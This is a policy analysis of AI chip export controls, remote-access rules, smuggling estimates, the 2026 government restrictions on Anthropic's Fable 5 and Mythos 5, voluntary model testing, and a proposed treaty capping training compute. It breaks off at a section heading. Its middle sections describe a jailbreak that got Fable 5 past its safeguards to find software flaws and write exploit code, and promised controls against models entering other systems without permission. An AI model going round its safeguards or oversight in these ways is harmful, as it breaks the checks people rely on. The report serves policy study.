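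In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, helped the company regain access to China.

A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The H200 is well within both limits, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, only just meets the first. The government seems to have set these limits to fit chips that companies already made, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit earlier limits.

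The licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. According to the law firm Pillsbury, buyers also had to screen remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples of the chips.

Each H200 has almost seven times the TPP of an H20, so this decision relaxed the limit on speed far more than Nvidia's redesign had. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* reports that Huang has defended sales to China by arguing that restrictions could strengthen Chinese competitors. If Chinese chipmakers can replace every chip Nvidia doesn't sell, restrictions achieve little and cost American companies revenue. But as long as Chinese factories can't meet demand, imported chips add to the country's total compute. In the three months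 to 26 July 2026, customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue from all products, according to Observer.

Under the trade truce, the government also suspended the affiliates rule until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a later notice extending the suspension.

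### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued much broader limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for three groups of countries. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets out the terms.

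| Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | No limit on quantity for most buyers |
| China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes | BIS would normally refuse a licence |
| All others | 790 million TPP per country by default, or up to twice that with security commitments |

The default cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. An individual customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Approved American and allied companies could build larger data centres abroad, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. They could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.

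The rule would also have controlled exports of model weights. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), it covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public, since a licence could no longer keep anyone from obtaining them. A developer could therefore exempt its own model by publishing the weights.

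Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. American companies and several allied governments had objected to it. The text remained in the regulations until November 2026, but the country caps never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. The control on model weights was dropped too, and in 2026 the government handled access to frontier models through orders on particular models.

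### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them in another country through remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. Some of the chips served local customers, some served Chinese companies remotely, and some probably went on to China.

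The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the site gives, or will give, companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips involved. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts.

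The limit also applies across linked data centres that share work as a single system. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an operator cannot avoid it by dividing its chips between two connected buildings. A data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence for the new use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer who trains models for a Chinese company.

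Chip suppliers must collect information about how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough of it, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Both therefore have a reason to keep good records, though small operators may struggle to trace the owners of every customer.

BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. US-headquartered companies can still receive chips in the first five countries without a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. National Law Review (2026) says the reports must identify the parties and their parent companies, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity. The exemption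 gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

Data centres that were already renting out more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case.

The rule leaves at least two large uses unrestricted. It does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because they are not exports. It also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users, if the supplier files a report. The same chips can also train language models, so the exemption depends on reliable information about what customers are doing. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to give recommender systems only the 90-day transition, which conflicts with the exemption in its text.

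### Whether earlier rules already covered renting

BIS presents part of the new rule as a clarification. Since 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. BIS now says the phrase always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or rented more than half of the data centre's compute. It advises companies that violated the 2023 requirement under this reading to report themselves.

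Many companies had understood the law differently. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. Other law firms' analyses, including Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), describe renting as a gap that the new rule closes.

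The companies have the stronger case on ordinary rentals. In May 2025 BIS called the training of AI models for Chinese companies at rented data centres a warning sign of possible military use, which would be an odd description if it already prohibited the practice. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over renting. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS's reading is more convincing when a Chinese company paid for the chips or rented a whole data centre before the chips arrived, because the supplier then arguably shipped them for that company.

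Governments in the earlier cases mostly reinterpreted a text to escape a limit, but BIS has reinterpreted one to extend a limit to conduct the text seemed to permit. A court may have to decide whether BIS had that authority, and until then companies cannot be sure which past rentals were lawful.

### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. To convert the limit into FLOP, divide it by 16, the bit length of the numbers that developers commonly use for training:

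12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of their peak speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Training run | Total FLOP | Time needed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 12 days |
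| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.3 × 10^24 | about 4 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.1 × 10^25 | a little over 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights | 10^26 | over 10 years |

OpenAI and Meta published the totals for GPT-3 and Llama. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is calculated from the sizes of the model and its training data, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the figure for GPT-4. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of its work, could roughly halve the times.

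A company within the limit could not train a model on the scale of today's largest in a useful amount of time, but it could train a model like DeepSeek-V3, adapt an existing model, or serve many users. The limit applies to computing speed, so a customer can keep computing below it indefinitely.

The limit also applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres rather than to a customer's worldwide total. A company could rent amounts below the limit from several unconnected operators and use them for separate experiments or to serve customers. It would find it hard to use them for one large training run without linking the sites, and linked sites would be counted together.

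### Checking where chips go

BIS checks some exports by visiting the buyer and comparing the equipment on site with the shipping records. It had only about a dozen officers posted abroad for this work in 2025, and visits in China require the agreement of China's Commerce Ministry. A visit shows where the chips were on one day, and it may not show even that unless the officers record serial numbers or test the equipment.

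In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. Prosecutors alleged the group used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The New START nuclear arms treaty used unique identifiers to address a similar problem.

Investigators have also found smaller networks. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case in Texas in which a group had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Such cases prove that smuggling happens but give little indication of how much investigators miss.

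Suppliers know more about their customers than BIS does, but they earn money from each sale. Nvidia set up an export control committee in November 2026, and its existing trade compliance team will report to the committee, according to *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026). The Commerce Department had investigated one of Nvidia's large customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, over possible smuggling. Business Today notes that the allegations remain unproven, and Megaspeed says its business is legitimate.

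US agencies also disagreed about what to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of frustrating attempts to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. Agencies that disagree may therefore fail to act for months, even when they have good information about a customer.

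Governments in the countries that import the chips could help monitor them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare these figures with suppliers' monthly reports. A site that reports 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 2,000 would warrant an inspection.

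American lawmakers have also proposed requiring exported chips to confirm their location. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives an answer after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. An answer from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

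A chip's owner can delay its answer to a location check, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the answer arrive sooner. The chip would also sign each answer with a secret key so that another machine could not reply in its place. The method would fail if someone extracted the key. It would work best against physical smuggling, but would not detect remote access, because a chip can serve a customer in Shanghai without leaving Malaysia. It might also deter lawful buyers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over concerns that the H20 might contain tracking or remote shutdown features, which Nvidia denied.

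### How many chips reached China anyway

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on court cases, news reports and sellers' claims, so they may have counted some chips twice and missed others.

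The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. At about $60,000 per chip, that would be roughly 17,000 chips, or close to 70,000 a year at the same rate. The annual figure is about half the median estimate for 2024, but it is based on the newspaper's minimum.

Lawful sales of redesigned chips were probably at least as important as smuggling. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more than a million H20s in 2024. A million H20s have the same total TPP as about 150,000 H100s. They would have added roughly as much processing speed as the smuggled chips, if the median estimate of smuggling is right and those chips were mostly H100s. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, the H20s would have added several times as much as the smuggled chips.

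The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made processors for a Chinese customer, and these later turned up in Huawei's AI chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them. Each has roughly a third of an H100's TPP, so together they could equal more than 600,000 H100s, although Huawei would have lost some while assembling finished chips.

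The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which made manufacturers check their customers more carefully. BIS tightened those checks again in November 2026. If the estimate is about right, this one failure to identify a customer gave China more compute than several years of smuggling at the median rate. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, for which no comparable public estimate exists.

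## Limits on who may use frontier models, 2026

Chip controls affect who can build a powerful model, but foreign users without advanced chips can still use one that an American company runs in its own data centre. In June 2026 the US government directly restricted this foreign use for the first time, with an order covering two models from the American developer Anthropic. The order was unilateral, like the chip controls. The closest things to agreements in this case are companies' promises to the government, nearly all of them voluntary.

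### The order of 12 June

In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it for cyber defence. The announcement alarmed the White House, and on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains that the order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

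Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the public version, Fable 5, had safeguards against helping with hacking or sensitive biology, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of defenders. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by teiss, that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

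On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

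Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including users who were not foreign.

The government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from people who fix such flaws (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

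These tests weaken the case for the order, though Anthropic ran them itself and had a great deal of revenue at stake. The administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct. Officials said the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). They had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

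### The terms of return

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, including to their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The order still covered Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

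He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

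In its own, more detailed statement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. It had already trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

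The order covered two models, but Anthropic's promise to work on protocols also covers models it has not built yet. In that respect, the company's obligations grew when the formal limit ended. They are also hard to fulfill, because nobody can say when a developer has finished addressing security risks.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he would use to lift the order, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested those models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lutnick's second letter referred to "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards", which gives other developers little idea of what their own models would have to pass.

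Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a more precise test. It would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added capability if weaker models can do the same work. A common scale would help governments decide when to act, but the companies drafting it sell the models that governments could use it to restrict. Finke expects the same conflict of interest in setting the conditions for raising a compute cap.

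The power to restore the controls resembles the snapback in the Iran deal but is much easier to use, because Lutnick does not have to wait 30 days, win a vote or show that Anthropic broke a promise. The order's legal basis is less secure. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the order applied laws about transferring technology to the mere use of a model. Fable 5's customers receive answers to their questions but never hold the weights.

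Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove thinks open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, did sue, according to Mondaq.

### When a request replaces an order

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. The company said it did so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

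| | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | An export control order | A request |
| Who could use the model at first | Nobody, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users | A small group of partners known to the government |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Time until a general release could go ahead | 18 days | 12 days |

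The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this "de facto licensing" and argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the voluntary testing programme as an involuntary approval system in practice. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

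The White House replies that it does not approve releases. The text of the executive order supports this, stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. An administration that wanted a licensing system would also have had trouble creating one openly. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a basis in statute. A request avoids that problem because a court has little to review if the company agrees.

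The restriction returned informally for GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest models overnight, and it waited for the government before the general launch. The informal restriction was milder, since some customers kept access throughout. OpenAI might have agreed even without the earlier order, because it had its own reasons to be careful with a model that could help hackers.

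The evidence since July is weaker because the government has kept its rules secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that officials finished the framework for reviewing new models by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

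Secrecy may keep hackers from learning which capabilities worry the government most, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether officials treat similar models alike. If one developer releases a model after ten days and its rival waits forty, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason is a real danger, a slow test or a political grudge. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the arrangement an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

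### Britain's testers have to wait

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and developers have usually given it access voluntarily before release. Before Fable 5 came out, for example, the institute helped look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports the request and a senior American official's explanation that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from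 UK agency*.

Anthropic had already not given the institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The American official described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access to Fable 5 and Astra, unless the British had always received access after the Americans.

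Going second can make testing much less useful. Suppose the American review takes the full 30 days and the British tests need another three weeks. The developer can delay its release until day 51, or release the model on day 30 and let the institute test it when the public is already using it. A company with close competitors will probably release on day 30.

The administration then reversed its request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' summary of that report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), says American developers can again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither government appears to have published terms for the change, so it is unclear whether the British still have to wait in some cases. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress's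 criticism of the system, still listed sharing with foreign governments among the issues the secret framework left unsettled, in *The Many Open Questions*.

The dispute matters for any international agreement on AI because a government is unlikely to rely solely on a rival's tests of the rival's own models. Britain is a close American ally with an experienced testing body, yet an unpublished request was enough to put its access in doubt. China would presumably find it much harder to get American models for testing, and the United States would have the same trouble with Chinese models that developers keep private.

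### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does much of this testing. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to let its predecessor test their models in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar arrangements in 2026. The tests cover hacking, biological risks and help with chemical weapons. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that CAISI had carried out about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI had not disclosed which models it tested or what changes it had negotiated in the new agreements.

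CAISI tests the models that companies submit, but no outside body checks whether they have submitted all the models they should. The agreements carry no known penalty, so a developer that stops cooperating mainly loses the government's goodwill. That goodwill has mattered more since June, because the department that runs these voluntary tests also ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns how the companies control their own models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight and notes that the Accord is not a law. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

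| What the companies promised | Who checks it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on dangerous capabilities and on models entering other systems without permission | An internal team | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to test those controls | An external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | 31 December 2026 |
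| An independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed | No outside body | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

Each company chooses its own auditor, and the Accord sets no common testing method, so the results could be very hard to compare. If a model breaks into another system once in every 1,000 attempts at a task, an auditor who runs the task 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen, while one who runs it 3,000 times has a 95% chance. Both could honestly report that they had tested for the problem. The companies have said they will meet regularly to develop shared standards, which may narrow these differences.

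The Accord specifies no penalty. An auditor who finds a serious failure reports it to the company's board, which decides what to do. A company that publicly claimed to have passed an audit it had failed might break laws against deceiving customers or investors, but one that missed a deadline would probably face only criticism. Like the WTO's reviews of trade policy, the Accord relies on embarrassment, which works only if someone publishes the findings.

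### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A developer can also limit itself without a government asking it to. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The policy had some effect. In May 2025, for example, the company introduced stricter security and new safeguards against biological weapons for Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's next level of danger.

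Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the promise to pause with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic would now consider holding back if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but it would not stop alone while others were level or ahead.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its rivals went ahead. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also said that the science of measuring these dangers was less advanced than it had hoped in 2023, so it often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

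Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called the change understandable but worrying. He told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Other critics thought the company had kept its promise only until doing so looked likely to become expensive. Both criticisms have some force, but the argument about competition is also sound within limits, since one company's pause would do little if several others could build the same model within months.

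But the new condition would do little to stop a close race. If three developers each promise to hold back only when they are well ahead, and all three are roughly level, none of them has to hold back. A joint commitment could avoid this, because each company would give up less by stopping. CBS News reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

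The pledge was also weak because Anthropic wrote it, judged whether its own models had reached the thresholds, and could replace the text whenever its board agreed. It didn't need anyone else's consent, whereas importers would have needed exporters' consent to keep their textile quotas past 2005.

### What a developer can monitor

A developer that runs a model on machines it controls can see which account sent each request and which card paid for it, and it can save the conversation. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services, according to CyberScoop. If investigators discover a new jailbreak, they can search the previous 30 days for accounts that have already used it and close them.

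Providers cannot be sure who is using an account. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so investigators had to look for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment details and nearly identical requests.

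Nationality is harder to check than an account. A user's internet address gives a rough location, but the user can disguise it, and a Chinese citizen in London looks the same in the company's records as a British one. The developer could ask for passports, and Mondaq reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect nationality data. A business customer may share one connection among thousands of employees, so Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers as well as developers to consider their own checks. These checks could stop casual use by people the rule excludes, but they would be much less effective against an intelligence service, which can use the identity of someone who is allowed access.

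Checking ownership works better when the list of users is short. The government could examine about a hundred organisations before giving them access to Mythos 5, but it could not examine Fable 5's millions of users. Even a short list can cause disputes. Semafor reports that American officials had objected to an earlier Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, because they thought it was too close to China.

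Testers' access is also fairly easy to record, since the developer knows which institute received which model and when. It is harder to confirm that the public later received the same model. A developer could use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them, to show that the two versions match. Testers would still need a way to check the fingerprint on the developer's own servers, and it would not reveal changes to safeguards outside the weights.

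Once a developer publishes the weights, almost all of this monitoring stops. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without an account, and no company sees the requests. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Models with published weights can weaken limits on private ones. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, whose weights were published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anyone with a copy of Kimi K2.7 could still find those flaws after Fable 5 was shut down. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the government's voluntary review would leave out cheaper open models. The exemption spares small developers and researchers a review they could hardly afford, and many of these models are well behind the frontier. But if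 an exempt model later turns out to be dangerous, the government cannot have it shut down as it did Fable 5, because no company would be able to switch off the copies.

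## Proposed limits on training compute and how they would be checked

Controls on chips and model access limit what people can buy or use, but some researchers want governments to agree to limit training itself. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published one of the most detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would halt progress towards AI that far surpasses people until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that carries it out.

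### What the draft would forbid and allow

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The ceiling is low, at about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. Scher and colleagues chose a level they expect to be safe with 2025 methods.

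The lower limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are already public. Governments can still stop developers from improving those models much. Without this lower limit, a developer could take a large model such as Llama 3.1 405B and lawfully add almost 10^24 FLOP of further training.

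A developer who wants to train in the monitored range must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. A developer could try to avoid these requirements by splitting one model's training into a hundred successive runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, since the draft's definition of a training run does not clearly combine their compute.

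A second rule would slow training outside monitored facilities by requiring any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to move these larger groups into declared facilities and register each chip's type, location, connections and, where possible, serial number. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

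Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. The technical body could exempt narrow systems, such as medical tools and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling. But the agreement would ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because either could undermine the limits.

The largest activity the draft leaves unrestricted is the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much on their own. They also warned that checking how people use a model is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Models have improved a great deal since then, as Mythos's ability to find software flaws shows, so the systems left running under an agreement signed now would be more dangerous than those they had in mind.

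### Finding data centres and counting chips

Inspectors would start with the largest sites. Satellites can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size, its heat and its electrical substation, since the chips alone draw 7 megawatts. An owner might disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, so inspectors would also visit places such as aluminium smelters. For smaller sites, officials would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, and interviews with the technicians who install servers and cooling. Sites with fewer than about 100 chips would be difficult to find.

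| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times, from the draft agreement's appendix, assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and reach half their peak speed. Under the schedule, governments would register most clusters at about the time those clusters could first pass the ceiling. But the schedule conflicts with the main text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, including the smallest.

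Inspectors would count chips by comparing what factories sold with what owners declared. Even if they found 99.9% of the million H100s a country had bought, the missing 1,000 could be used to exceed the training compute ceiling in 12 days. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the absolute number of missing chips rather than the percentage.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because their owners have the most reason to hide them. The draft estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. New chips would be much easier to track. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the memory they need, so inspectors could record most chips before they left the factory. China is building its own supply chain, which would need the same monitoring.

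### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

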